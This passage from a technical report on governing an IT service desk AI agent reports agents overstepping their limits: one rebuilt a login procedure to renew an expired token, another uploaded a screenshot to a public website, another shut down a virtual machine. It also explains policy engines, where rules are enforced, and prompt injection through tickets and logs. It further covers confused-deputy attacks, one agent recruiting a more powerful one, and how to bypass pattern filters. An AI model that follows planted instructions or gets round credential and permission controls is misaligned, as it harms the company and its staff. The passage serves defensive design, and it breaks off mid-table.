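Five rules cover part of the company's table. The engine checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. If nothing matches, it denies the call.

| Rule | Result | Operation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Unlock or reset | The account belongs to an administrator or the security team |
| 2 | Ask | Restart | The service is in production, unless all of rule 5's conditions hold |
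| 3 | Allow | Unlock | The account is ordinary |
| 4 | Allow | Reset | The account is ordinary, and its owner passed an identity check in the last 15 minutes |
| 5 | Allow | Restart | Production; declared outage; service on the list of 12; CMDB entry confirmed within 90 days; fewer than two restarts in this incident |

Five requests then produce these results:

| Request | Deny rules | Ask rules | Allow rules | Result |
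|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unlock a clerk's account | No match | No match | Rule 3 matches | Allow |
| B. Reset a clerk's password after an identity check on a colleague's account | No match | No match | Rule 4 fails: wrong account | Deny by default |
| C. Reset an administrator's password after a valid identity check | Rule 1 matches | Not reached | Not reached | Deny |
| D. Restart the order system in a declared outage; all conditions met, one restart so far | No match | Rule 2's exception applies | Rule 5 matches | Allow |
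| E. Restart it again; two restarts so far | No match | Rule 2 matches | Not reached | Ask |

Request B shows why rule 4 has to tie the identity check to the account. If the rule required only that somebody had passed a check, an attacker who had stolen one employee's identity could pass as that employee and then ask for anyone's password.

Rule 1 protects against later mistakes. It isn't needed to stop request C, which rule 4 would not have allowed anyway. But if someone adds a rule that allows resets for the whole IT department, rule 1 still prevents the agent from performing them for that department's administrators.

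Requests D and E have the same operation, target and arguments, and differ only in the number of earlier restarts. Without the exception in rule 2, the engine would return "ask" for every production restart, and rule 5 would never take effect. In Azure's order the exception would be unnecessary, because "allow" takes precedence over "ask". A company that moves its rules to another engine therefore has to check the precedence again, even if it translates every rule correctly.

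### Rego and Cedar

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine for infrastructure and applications. A fragment of rule 5 looks like this in Rego:

```
result := "allow" if {
  input.operation == "restart_service"
  input.outage_declared
  input.restarts_this_incident < 2
}
```

Every line inside a Rego rule's braces must hold for the rule to apply. Because a rule can return any value, its author can express "ask" as easily as "allow". But Rego does not automatically give denials precedence, so the author has to program it. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes rules, each rule that allows something repeats a check that no denial applies. If an author omits that check from one rule, denials no longer affect that rule.

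Cedar is a narrower language, with default deny and the priority of denials built in:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"restart_service", resource)
when {
  context.outage_declared &&
  context.restarts_this_incident < 2
};
```

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, which makes it fast and predictable. It can only permit or forbid a request. To add an "ask" option, a company can give the agent a tool for requesting approval and forbid the action unless a matching approval is on record. In an example from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a refund above $500 requires a supervisor's approval of the same charge within the previous 30 minutes.

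Plain Cedar cannot express that rule because it depends on what happened earlier. AWS made its engine for agents generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine checks calls that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools. Customers now write its rules in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar that adds conditions on the session's history, such as how often an event occurred or the total of a series of amounts. Existing Cedar rules still work. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that AWS intends the published interpreter for experiments, not production, although AgentCore already supports the language.

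Dogwood could express part of the running total proposed earlier for changes to a single account, but it counts only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count, as AWS's *Temporal policies* warns. If each ticket opens its own session, the agent can reset a password under one ticket and register a new phone under the next without triggering the rule. The company would have to keep and enforce each account's count in its own systems.

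Simultaneous calls can also defeat a limit. In a case that InfoQ retells, a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas adding up requests would make it deny the third. Similarly, if the company's outage rule counted only completed restarts, an agent could restart a service three times by sending the calls at once.

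### Rules must inspect arguments

Like the inventory, the rules must specify more than tool names. A rule that names only the scaling tool has to either allow a shutdown to zero copies or forbid routine scaling. The engine therefore needs to read the number of copies, preferably from a separate field.

Some tools accept a command as a line of text. Azure's rules can match patterns in these commands, but a pattern that blocks commands containing "--replicas=0" misses "--replicas 0", which has the same effect. Microsoft's shorthand for command tools also leaves out Python, so a rule that uses it to deny every delete command does not stop a Python script from deleting the same resource. For tools that do not run commands, Azure's patterns match only the tool's name, and a company that wants to check the arguments has to write a hook.

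AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes an alternative for operations scripts, a scripting environment with no direct access to the machine. Each time a script tries to read a file or restart a service, the environment checks that operation against a Cedar rule. Because the check applies to what the script attempts to do, the script's wording doesn't matter.

### A published listing as a test case

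Podala Narasimha's Rego listing shows how easily rules depart from the table they are meant to implement. Six calls come out as follows under his earlier table and under the listing:

| Call | Level in the paper | Result from the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in development | Automatic | Denied |
| Restart in staging | Automatic, with notice | Denied |
| Restart in production | Approval | Approval |
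| Deletion in development | Approval | Denied |
| Scaling to zero in production | Denied | Denied |
| Scaling from 50 copies to 1 in production | Approval | Approval |

Only three rules in the listing allow anything. One covers reading, another covers proposing a change for review, and the last sends disruptive operations such as restarts to a person. The last rule applies only in namespaces (sections of the cluster) whose names begin with "prod-". A restart in "dev-payments" matches none of the three, so the default denies it.

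This error is on the safe side, but a hasty fix could make the policy unsafe. For example, a rule that allows restarts in any namespace whose name does not begin with "prod-" would also let the agent restart production services in a namespace called "payments". A safer fix is to list the development namespaces by name.

The ban on scaling to zero works as written but covers little. It checks only whether the requested number of copies is zero and has no access to the current number. It therefore does not forbid a cut from 50 copies to one, which could bring down a busy service almost as surely. In production a person must approve that call, but they may not notice how large the cut is. The company could supply the current number as context and deny any cut of more than half. It should also test what happens if the agent sends "0" as text, because Rego does not treat text and numbers as equal,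 so the ban would not apply.

Podala Narasimha reports no attack tests on his listings. He calls them illustrative, but a company that copied them would also copy the mismatches.

### Testing the rules

A unit test would have revealed each of those mismatches. It sends the engine one invented request and compares the result with the one expected from the autonomy table. The most useful requests fall just on either side of a limit, such as the second and third restarts, or CMDB entries confirmed 90 and 91 days ago. Other requests should leave out a field or name the wrong account.

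Unit tests also settle questions that the documentation leaves open. According to the AWS article on drafting rules, a refund that the engine denied still counts towards a limit on attempts. However, AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says that the "request" events counted by such limits are recorded for "authorized" requests, and that denials are recorded as errors. A test with one denied call would show which description is correct.

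The company can replay old tickets to find cases that nobody thought of. Three months of tickets contain 6,690 actions. If the rules match the table, the engine should allow 5,430, ask about 1,170 and deny 90. A different split points to a wrong rule or missing records. For example, if technicians never logged identity checks, rule 4 would deny all 1,140 password resets. The replay must use the CMDB as it was on the day of each action. It shows only what technicians did, and an agent might have acted differently.

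Shadow running tests the rules on the agent's own calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the engine evaluates a new rule against live traffic and records the result without enforcing it. One metric counts the calls whose outcome the rule would have changed. AWS treats a sustained zero as a sign that the rule would not block current traffic. But a misspelled rule that never matches anything also produces a zero count, so the company should check the separate count of matches. It should also test the rules on invented requests for rare events, since a two-week trial may not include a declared outage.

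AWS has a log-only setting for individual rules and another for the whole policy engine. When the engine is in log-only mode, the gateway enforces none of its rules, including those marked active. A company that tests its first rule set this way on a live agent has no policy limits on that agent, and should give it read-only access during the test.

Cedar allows a further check that covers every possible request. Its analysis tool translates the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for contradictions. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that can never allow anything because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. The tool also finds rules that always apply and denials that completely cancel a permission.

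The tool can also compare two versions of a rule set. In another AWS example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition goods. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The tool reports the new version as "more permissive". The change ticket for any edit to the company's rules should include the comparison result.

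InfoQ points out that this analysis does not work on Dogwood's conditions about history. The Cedar fragment above avoids the problem by taking the number of restarts as an input, but then another system has to count them correctly. Developers can also bypass the checks when they create a rule. AWS's sample command for a log-only rule sets the engine to ignore all findings.

### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

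A company can also write its rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Researchers have measured how well this works since 2024, when the benchmark tau-bench tested agents serving simulated customers under a written policy. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, covers airlines, shops and telecoms. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into requests that the agent must refuse and changes that it must carry out correctly. To pass, the agent has to leave the database in the right state and meet conditions stated in words. The telecom tasks are the most similar to service desk work because customers have to perform some steps themselves.

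CRMArena-Pro, an enterprise benchmark from 2025, tests whether agents in customer management systems avoid disclosing confidential information. A high score on such tests is encouraging, but it reflects general competence as well as rule-following, and it is an average. If the invented company's agent followed its written rules in 99% of its 2,230 monthly actions, it would still break them about 22 times a month.

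*SOCpilot* (2026), which is closer to IT operations, compares policy text in the prompt with enforcement in code for agents that respond to security incidents. Adding the policy to the prompt made a Claude model less compliant and had almost no practical effect on a GPT model. The models had already left out some steps from the analysts' own workflows, and enforcement in code removed no others. The study covers one declared set of actions and policies, so the result may not carry over to other models or tasks. Still, it shows that a company cannot assume that a longer prompt makes its agent more compliant.

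Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, argue against relying on code alone because following a policy often depends on the conversation, for example on whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change. An engine that reads only a call's arguments has no access to the conversation. They add a second language model that reads the dialogue and the policy before a call goes ahead and explains what to correct. On τ²-bench, it caught more violations than argument checks did while blocking fewer calls. It also maintained its refusal accuracy in three adversarial tests.

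A second model can still misread a policy, and three tests do not cover everything an attacker might try. It makes sense to use the model alongside coded rules, without letting it override their denials. Some of the missing context can also be recorded as data. For example, if the customer confirms by pressing a button, the engine can check for that event.

The prompt is still useful for telling the agent what to do after a denial, so that it does not keep trying. The company can also hide tools that the agent is never allowed to use. AWS's gateway, for example, omits from the agent's tool list any operation that the rules would always deny.

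### Rules that language models draft

Most companies have already written their rules in prose, and a language model can translate them. AWS's drafting tool first splits a document into single requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. The model translates the rest into Dogwood, and a compiler checks the grammar and the names of tools and fields. If the compiler finds an error, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. AWS claims that an earlier version made its drafts significantly more accurate by checking them with Cedar's analysis, but gives no figures.

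The compiler cannot check whether a rule matches its author's intent, as AWS acknowledges. In one of AWS's own examples, the prose rule blocks a transfer if it would bring the total over the past 12 hours above $50,000. The generated rule counts only the transfers in the current session, so a customer who opens a second session starts again from zero. A reader who does not know how the engine stores history would not see the difference.

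Prose policies also leave out details that a program needs. AWS advises policy authors to state the time window, the exact threshold, whose actions count, and whether a failed attempt counts. The invented company's limit of "two restarts per service per incident" leaves out whether failed attempts count. If one of the first two restarts times out, an engine that counts attempts sends the third to a person, but one that counts only successes lets the agent make it. The company should count attempts, because a failed restart during an outage is a warning sign.

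Some requirements still cannot be translated into policy rules. Dogwood has no condition for days of the week or public holidays, so it cannot directly express "no firewall changes outside the Saturday change window". A change calendar that the agent cannot edit could show whether the window is open, provided that the company can get that information to a system that enforces the restriction. A rule also cannot remove a confidential number from a ticket, because the engine can permit or deny a call but cannot edit it.

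### Drift and judgement

A correct rule can become wrong when its environment changes. If a supplier renames a tool, allow and deny rules for the old name both stop matching. Users soon complain about the failed allow rule, but not about the failed deny rule. Default deny still blocks the renamed tool unless a broader rule allows it, whereas Azure's fallback may let it run.

Most companies also have rules in more than one system, and these can become inconsistent over time. Podala Narasimha lists this among the remaining risks of his design, and his paper contains an example. Its table lets an agent delete things in development with a person's approval, but a second set of rules, inside Kubernetes, forbids agents to delete any workload, so the cluster would reject a workload deletion even after a person approved it. To catch such differences, the company can keep one set of test requests,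 based on the autonomy table, and run it against every system after each change.

Some decisions require judgement, and testing cannot turn them into rules that a program can check. A policy engine can check whether the agent may restart a service, but not whether a restart is wise. Similarly, the company's access policy grants entry to the finance folders "only if there is a business need". The nearest rule that a program can check is that the employee works in the finance department, but this would refuse an auditor who needs the files and admit a trainee who has no reason to read the directors' salaries. The company can show the system owner the employee's department, but the rule for access grants still has to return "ask".

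## Enforcing the rules outside the model

A policy decision matters only if a program applies it. If the policy engine denies a restart but the agent can also open a command line on the server, the agent can restart the service anyway. An enforcement point is a place in the system where a program applies the decision and can stop the call. A company can try to enforce its rules in the agent's prompt, the agent's own software, a gateway between the agent and its tools, or the system that the call would change. The choice depends on how far the company can trust the agent, and it has good reason to trust the agent very little because of the text the agent reads.

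### Why tickets, logs and emails are untrusted input

A language model receives the company's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in that material. In many companies, anyone who can email the service desk can open a ticket containing such instructions. Logs can contain them too, because machines copy in what outsiders type. For example, a failed login may leave the attempted user name in the log, and that name can be a sentence addressed to the agent. Podala Narasimha also identifies a risk in the descriptions of outside tools, which the model reads to decide when to use them and which a malicious supplier can change at any time. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a planted instruction can also influence its later work.

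Training and input filters make successful injections rarer, but Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that an injection succeeds and that the attacker then chooses every tool and argument. Although this assumption is too pessimistic for normal operation, it is a good test of a control, because a control that fails it depends on the model behaving well. The test also covers the model's own mistakes, because, as Microsoft points out in an August 2026 post about Azure SRE Agent, a hallucinated command and an injected one are identical by the time a system executes them.

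### Four places to stop a call

| Enforcement point | Information available there | How a harmful call gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation and everything the agent has read | The model ignores the rule or follows planted text |
| Hook in the agent's software | The call, its arguments and the session so far | The agent uses a channel the hook does not cover, or changes the hook |
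| Gateway | The call, its arguments, the caller's identity and facts from other systems | The agent reaches the target by another route |
| Target system's access control | The identity, the operation and the resource, for requests by any route | The identity has more rights than the task needs |

Rules in the prompt can draw on the most context but have the weakest enforcement, because nothing stops a call if the model disregards them. A hook is ordinary code, so planted text cannot override it. But hooks often run on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that writes and runs its own code may be able to read, alter or stop them. Microsoft moved its controls to a separate environment for this reason. It also recently closed a gap that had let the agent bypass the hooks by performing a blocked action through another channel.

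A gateway on a separate machine can look up an outage declaration or a CMDB date for itself, which makes it a good place for the policy engine. But it protects only the routes that pass through it. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, the network therefore lets the agent reach only the gateway, the language model and DNS. The agent cannot connect to the cluster's control interface, and the credentials for that interface stay with tool servers behind the gateway.

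The target system's own access control still applies if someone steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. However, it has no information about the ticket and often cannot inspect a request's arguments. For example, ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid scaling, but they cannot allow it while forbidding a reduction to zero replicas. That requires an additional admission check, in which the cluster examines the content of a request before accepting it.

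### One restart, from alert to audit entry

At 14:00 the invented company's monitoring system reports that 38% of requests to the order system are failing. The incident manager declares an outage at 14:03, which starts the agent. It reads the current error rate, the recent logs and the CMDB entry, which the system's owner confirmed 20 days ago. The model then proposes a restart of the order system in production. This proposal is only a structured request, so nothing has changed yet.

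Now suppose that someone has planted a line in the logs that blames the login server, and that the model believes it. The login server is not among the 12 services that the agent may restart alone. The two requests fare differently:

| Enforcement point | Check | Restart the order system | Restart the login server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions say to restart only listed services | Model proposes the call | Model should refuse, but the log line has persuaded it |
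| Hook | Agent has read a recent error rate and a CMDB entry for this service | Passes | Blocks the call, unless the agent has read both |
| Gateway | The company's policy rules | Rule 5 allows it | Rule 2 sends it to a person |
| Hosting platform | The agent's account may restart this service | Restarts the service | Refuses, because the account covers only the 12 services |

Before sending the command to restart the order system, the gateway gets the outage status from the incident system and counts the restart, so that three simultaneous calls cannot all count as the first. It then obtains a credential that works for this service for one minute. After the restart, the agent confirms that the error rate has fallen. The gateway writes the audit entry itself because an agent could leave out what went wrong. The entry records the alert, the exact call, the rule that allowed it, the evidence,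 the account used and the result.

The refusal in the last row is a problem because the company wants to allow other production restarts after approval. It needs a second account for those restarts, and the gateway should release that account's credential only when a matching approval is on record. Giving the agent's usual account permission to restart everything would be simpler, but it would remove the protection against a stolen token.

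The company also has to decide what happens when a check cannot run. If the gateway cannot reach the CMDB, it should not let the agent act alone. Podala Narasimha's admission check likewise rejects requests when it cannot run. During an outage, however, the systems behind the checks may be down too, so technicians need a way to restart services without going through the agent's gateway.

### Whose authority the agent uses

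Whether the hosting platform allows a request depends on the account that makes it. An agent can use its own service account, act on behalf of the user who asked, or take only the actions that the user may take and the company also permits the agent to take.

Suppose the agent's own account can read all personnel files and unlock accounts, but cannot change firewall rules. The choice of identity then affects three requests:

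| Request | Agent's own account (A) | On behalf of the user (U) | Intersection (U ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, the clerk, asks for the directors' salaries | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
| A network administrator asks for a ticket summary, and planted text asks for a firewall change | Refused | Succeeds | Refused |
| Maria asks the agent to unlock her own account | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |

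Maria's access to the salaries is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a low-privilege user gets a more powerful program to do what she could not do directly. The agent has every permission it needs and does as she asks, so neither it nor the file server detects anything unusual. Having the agent act with the user's permissions prevents this, but makes prompt injection more dangerous when the user is an administrator. Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user have prevents both problems.

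But the intersection also refuses the unlock, which is the kind of work service desks exist to do. In the running example, the unlocks, resets and installations that the agent performs alone make up 1,780 of the 2,230 monthly actions, and employees generally ask for them because they lack the rights to do them. The agent therefore needs authority that the requester does not have, and a policy rule has to limit whom it uses that authority for. Rule 4 does this by requiring an identity check on the account's owner. Rule 3 has no such condition, so Maria could have a colleague's account unlocked, but this is a smaller risk because an unlock does not give her the password.

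It is sensible to limit the agent to the intersection of its own rights and the requesting user's when it reads documents, and to use separate, narrow service accounts for unlocks, resets and installations. Text planted in a software request then cannot exploit the permission to reset passwords. A service account is also needed for the restart in the outage, because an alert triggered the restart and there was no requesting user whose rights could limit it.

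Podala Narasimha recommends a standard login procedure for limiting the agent to rights that it and the user both hold. The gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and each tool checks the rights of both. For Kubernetes he also suggests impersonation, in which the agent makes a request in the user's name. But his admission check applies only to callers whose names begin with the prefix for agent accounts. Kubernetes evaluates an impersonated request under the user's name, so the check would no longer stop the agent from deleting a program or scaling it to zero. A company that changes how its agent logs in should therefore rerun its tests at the target as well as at the gateway.

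### Run-as settings and role masks in ServiceNow

ServiceNow offers two run-as settings for agents. A "dynamic user" agent, the default, has the roles of whoever invoked it, while an "AI user" agent has a dedicated identity with fixed roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a task which would fail for a user with few privileges succeeds if the agent runs as an AI user with elevated roles. An agent needs such roles to unlock accounts for these users, but they also make a confused deputy attack possible, in which a user gets the agent to do something the user isn't authorized to do.

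Access control lists specify who may start an agent but do not limit what it does afterwards. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes this as a common source of confusion. If anyone in the company may start an agent that runs as a powerful AI user, everyone could use that user's permissions.

For dynamic users, role masking gives the agent only the roles that are both on an administrator's approved list and held by the user who invokes it. If Maria has the roles "employee" and "finance reader" and the list contains "employee" and "ticket editor", the agent runs with only the "employee" role. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* requires a mask for dynamic users, although administrators with elevated access can override this for a particular agent or workflow.

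A workflow can call an agent, which calls a tool, and each layer can have its own mask. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, a mask can only remove roles from the identity of the layer above, not add them. Suppose Maria starts a workflow that runs as an AI user with the roles "ticket editor" and "account administrator". The workflow calls a dynamic agent whose mask approves both roles, so the agent receives both, although Maria has neither. An agent set to "dynamic user" is therefore not always limited to the requester's roles, and a reviewer has to follow the whole chain from the person or trigger that started it.

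### Borrowed permissions in Azure

Azure SRE Agent has its own managed identity. An administrator chooses its permission level, Reader or Privileged, when creating the agent. When the agent requests temporary access for an action it lacks permission to perform, only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account can grant it, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. The agent returns to its own identity after the operation and keeps none of the borrowed permissions.

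Reader is a useful safeguard against the product's default for incident plans because the agent has to ask even in Autonomous mode. A Reader agent may start working on a live system at night, but it has to ask before repairing it. A Privileged agent with the same plan makes the repair without asking.

Even the Reader level permits some changes. Microsoft always assigns the agent a role that lets it acknowledge and close alerts and edit monitoring settings across the whole subscription (the billing and management unit that contains the company's Azure resources). An injected instruction could therefore make a "read-only" agent close the alert that would have exposed an attack. The agent's settings let administrators remove its access to an entire group of resources, but not a single permission. A company that wants the agent to restart the order system but never touch payroll should keep the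 two systems in separate groups from the beginning.

### Credentials that expire

A stolen password may work for months, whereas a stolen short-lived credential works only for minutes. Microsoft found that a short lifetime alone was not enough. In an early test, an agent's access token for GitHub, a site that stores program code, expired during a task. The agent read its own software's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens, including one for renewing access, to its files.

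In the redesigned system, programs in the agent's environment receive a placeholder instead of a credential. A proxy outside that environment replaces the placeholder with a real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A placeholder for sending code to one repository does not work for another, even on the same site. This design protects against theft and reuse, but if the agent requests the wrong operation through an approved route, the proxy still supplies a valid credential.

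### What researchers found in ServiceNow's agents

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that a harmless ServiceNow agent that reads planted text could recruit a more powerful agent to copy data, change records or send emails (The Hacker News, 2025). The agents could find one another because ServiceNow's default settings placed them in the same team and made them discoverable. AppOmni says the attack worked even with the product's protection features enabled.

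The agents ran with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, even if the person who planted the text had far fewer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that in the tests, a low-privileged user planted instructions in data that a more privileged user's agent later processed. This is the same problem as the administrator's ticket summary in the table above, with the added step of one agent recruiting another. Recruitment also makes it unreliable to rate each agent's risk separately. If an agent that only sorts tickets can call on one that resets passwords, the company has to rate the sorting agent by what the whole team of agents can do.

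ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it clarified its documentation. It also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research, wanted the feature to be opt-in and told AdExchanger that the only real fix was human involvement. That seems too strong, since AppOmni also recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams, which removes the route to the more powerful agent without adding an approval. It also recommends running powerful agents in supervised mode, turning off a setting that can override that mode, and monitoring, which AppOmni sells.

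In January 2026, ServiceNow disclosed a different kind of flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let an outsider without a login impersonate a legitimate user. AppOmni had found it the previous October. TechTarget's *News brief* traces it to weak authentication in an older chatbot and explains that the newer agents made the consequences worse. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It also replaced the affected credentials, disabled the agent involved and said it had no evidence of earlier exploitation. No policy rule about the requester protects against such a flaw, because the gateway receives a valid identity for the wrong person.

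Later disclosures concerned the platform the agents run on. On 13 July 2026, ServiceNow released patches for a flaw that could let someone without an account execute code there. Researchers confirmed attacks by 17 July, according to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) relayed the reports three days later. ServiceNow had protected its hosted systems months earlier, so the flaw mainly endangered customers who run the software themselves. Arghire's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company patched three more flaws of maximum severity, two of which allowed remote code execution. ServiceNow said it knew of no malicious exploitation of one code injection flaw published that month, according to INCIBE's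 *CVE-2026-18885* (2026).

These flaws affect where a company should enforce its rules, even though they are unrelated to how well a model follows instructions. ServiceNow told TechTarget that its AI specialists run inside a system that has managed risk and approvals for two decades. If the agent, its permissions, the approvals and the audit log are all on that system, an attacker who can execute code there may be able to compromise them all. The invented company should keep at least one check on a separate system. For example, its staff directory could block the agent's account from resetting an administrator's password, even if ServiceNow has approved the reset.

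In April 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a gateway that can disable an agent and its tools, with or without human approval, after the system detects a prompt injection. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* gives August as the planned release date. Such a gateway can limit further damage only if the system detects the injection, whereas withholding permissions from the agent protects the company even when nobody notices the attack.

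### What measured defences achieve and cost

Researchers have tested several defences of this kind, mostly on simulated office work. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. It measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

*Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) checks every tool call and its arguments against coded rules outside the model. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss in completed tasks. The method is similar to the invented company's policy engine, and both let through harmful calls that satisfy the rules. An attacker who knows the rules will look for such calls, but a benchmark's prepared attacks may not include any.

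*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which changes the design of the agent. One model writes a plan from the user's request before it reads any outside material. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call. Planted text can still produce a wrong fact, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If the invented company lost the same seven percentage points, technicians would receive about 156 more actions a month, or seven per working day.

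CaMeL's design suits a service desk less well than an office assistant. It treats the user's request as trusted, but on a service desk the request is the ticket, which an impostor may have written. Troubleshooting also depends on reading a log and then deciding what to do, which is difficult when the agent has to plan before it reads the log.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), works as a hook. Each of its rules specifies an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and its checks added only milliseconds of delay. That delay is negligible in the outage example, where finding an approver takes ten minutes. But up to a tenth of unsafe executions still got through, which is too many if they include storage deletions.

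None of the three studies tested an agent with write access to a company's IT systems. Bilal and colleagues classify such findings as evidence transferred from another field and warn against treating a transferred design principle as validated in operations. The 2026 studies *SOCpilot* and *PolicyGuard*, discussed earlier, come closer, but neither shows how often a service desk agent with all four enforcement points would still do harm. Podala Narasimha's paper on a layered design doesn't show this either. It contains a table of threats and controls, four attack scenarios worked through on paper, and a plan for future tests, but no measured attack-success or overhead figures.

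### Restricting the environment and not the agent

In its August 2026 post, Microsoft argues that companies should spend less effort on restricting the agent and more on restricting the environment in which it works. Its reasoning is that an agent will eventually do anything the environment permits, whether by mistake or because someone manipulated it. Inside the environment, the agent can install programs and write code freely. Controls outside it decide which systems it can reach and whose authority it uses. Microsoft bases the argument on a year of running Azure SRE Agent and on four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

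| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt a login procedure when its token expired | Separated the agent's code from the software that issues credentials | Misuse of a credential during a permitted call |
| Sent a test screenshot to a public website to have the text read | Blocked network destinations by default | Data leaves through a permitted destination |
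| Found a customer's credential and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Began an internal trial of a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them | The filter misses a secret |
| Shut down a virtual machine after the logging service failed partway through five safety checks | Began building a guard that scores the operation, the target and the evidence | A bad decision based on evidence that looks sound |

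The argument is convincing for the first two incidents. Blocking connections to unknown websites prevents uploads even when the model doesn't follow a prompt that forbids them. The argument also holds as models improve, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but each one can still do as much harm. A company also can't assume that a newer model will stay within the limits it is given. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

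A service desk agent cannot work in an environment that blocks every dangerous action, because its job includes some of them. It has to be able to reset passwords, so the environment will also allow a reset for an impostor unless the identity check stops it. Even with outside websites blocked, data can leak through the agent's replies to whoever opened a ticket. The intersection of permissions reduces this risk by limiting what the agent can read.

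The virtual machine incident is the hardest case for Microsoft's argument because the agent had valid authority but used it wrongly. If the gateway had required a recorded pass for all five checks, it would have refused the shutdown when the logging service failed, without judging the agent's reasoning. The company can use the same rule wherever it can list the required evidence in advance, as it did for restarts during an outage.

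A decision can be bad even when the evidence for it is complete, and Microsoft says the guard meant to catch such cases is the least settled part of its design. For now, Microsoft says its production rule lets the agent read freely, sends every change to a person and blocks deletions. This is stricter than the default it gives customers, whose new incident plans are still set to Autonomous. It is also stricter than the invented company's levels, which let the agent make 1,810 changes a month on its own. Permissions and network boundaries can't replace the judgement needed for access grants and firewall changes, so the company still sends 390 actions a month to an approver.

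## Designing the human approval step

The invented company sends 390 actions a month to an approval gate, where each tool call waits until an authorised reviewer accepts or refuses it. The gate is useful only if the reviewer can tell a wrong call from a right one. In the earlier cost formula, d was the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches. The company can raise or lower d by changing what each request shows, who receives it and how many requests arrive in a day.

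### What the approver sees

Many products show the approver only the next command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on files and traces 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

Suppose Daniel Osei in purchasing asks for a supplier's new system to be able to reach the order system. The agent proposes a firewall rule, and a network engineer receives this request:

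| Part of the request | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Daniel Osei, purchasing, through the service desk agent | Login and ticket systems |
| Exact call | Add rule: allow 203.0.113.0/24 to reach the order system on port 443, no end date | The call itself |
| Reason and evidence | "Supplier's new system must connect"; link to the supplier's email, which names one address, 203.0.113.20 | The agent, with a link to the original |
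| Effect | 256 outside addresses could reach the order system; none can today | Dry run |
| Undo plan | Delete the rule (one minute); this does not recover data already sent out | Runbook |
| Answer needed by | 16:00 today | Gateway |

The supplier needs one address, but the agent would open 256. In the call itself, the only sign of the mistake is the ending "/24", which a hurried engineer could easily overlook. The effect line makes the mistake much harder to miss. This line comes from a dry run, in which software calculates the result of a change without making it.

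The agent supplies only the reason for the action in an approval request. The gateway fills in the rest, because an agent that has misread a ticket, or followed instructions planted in it, will probably misdescribe its own action too.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen:

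| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
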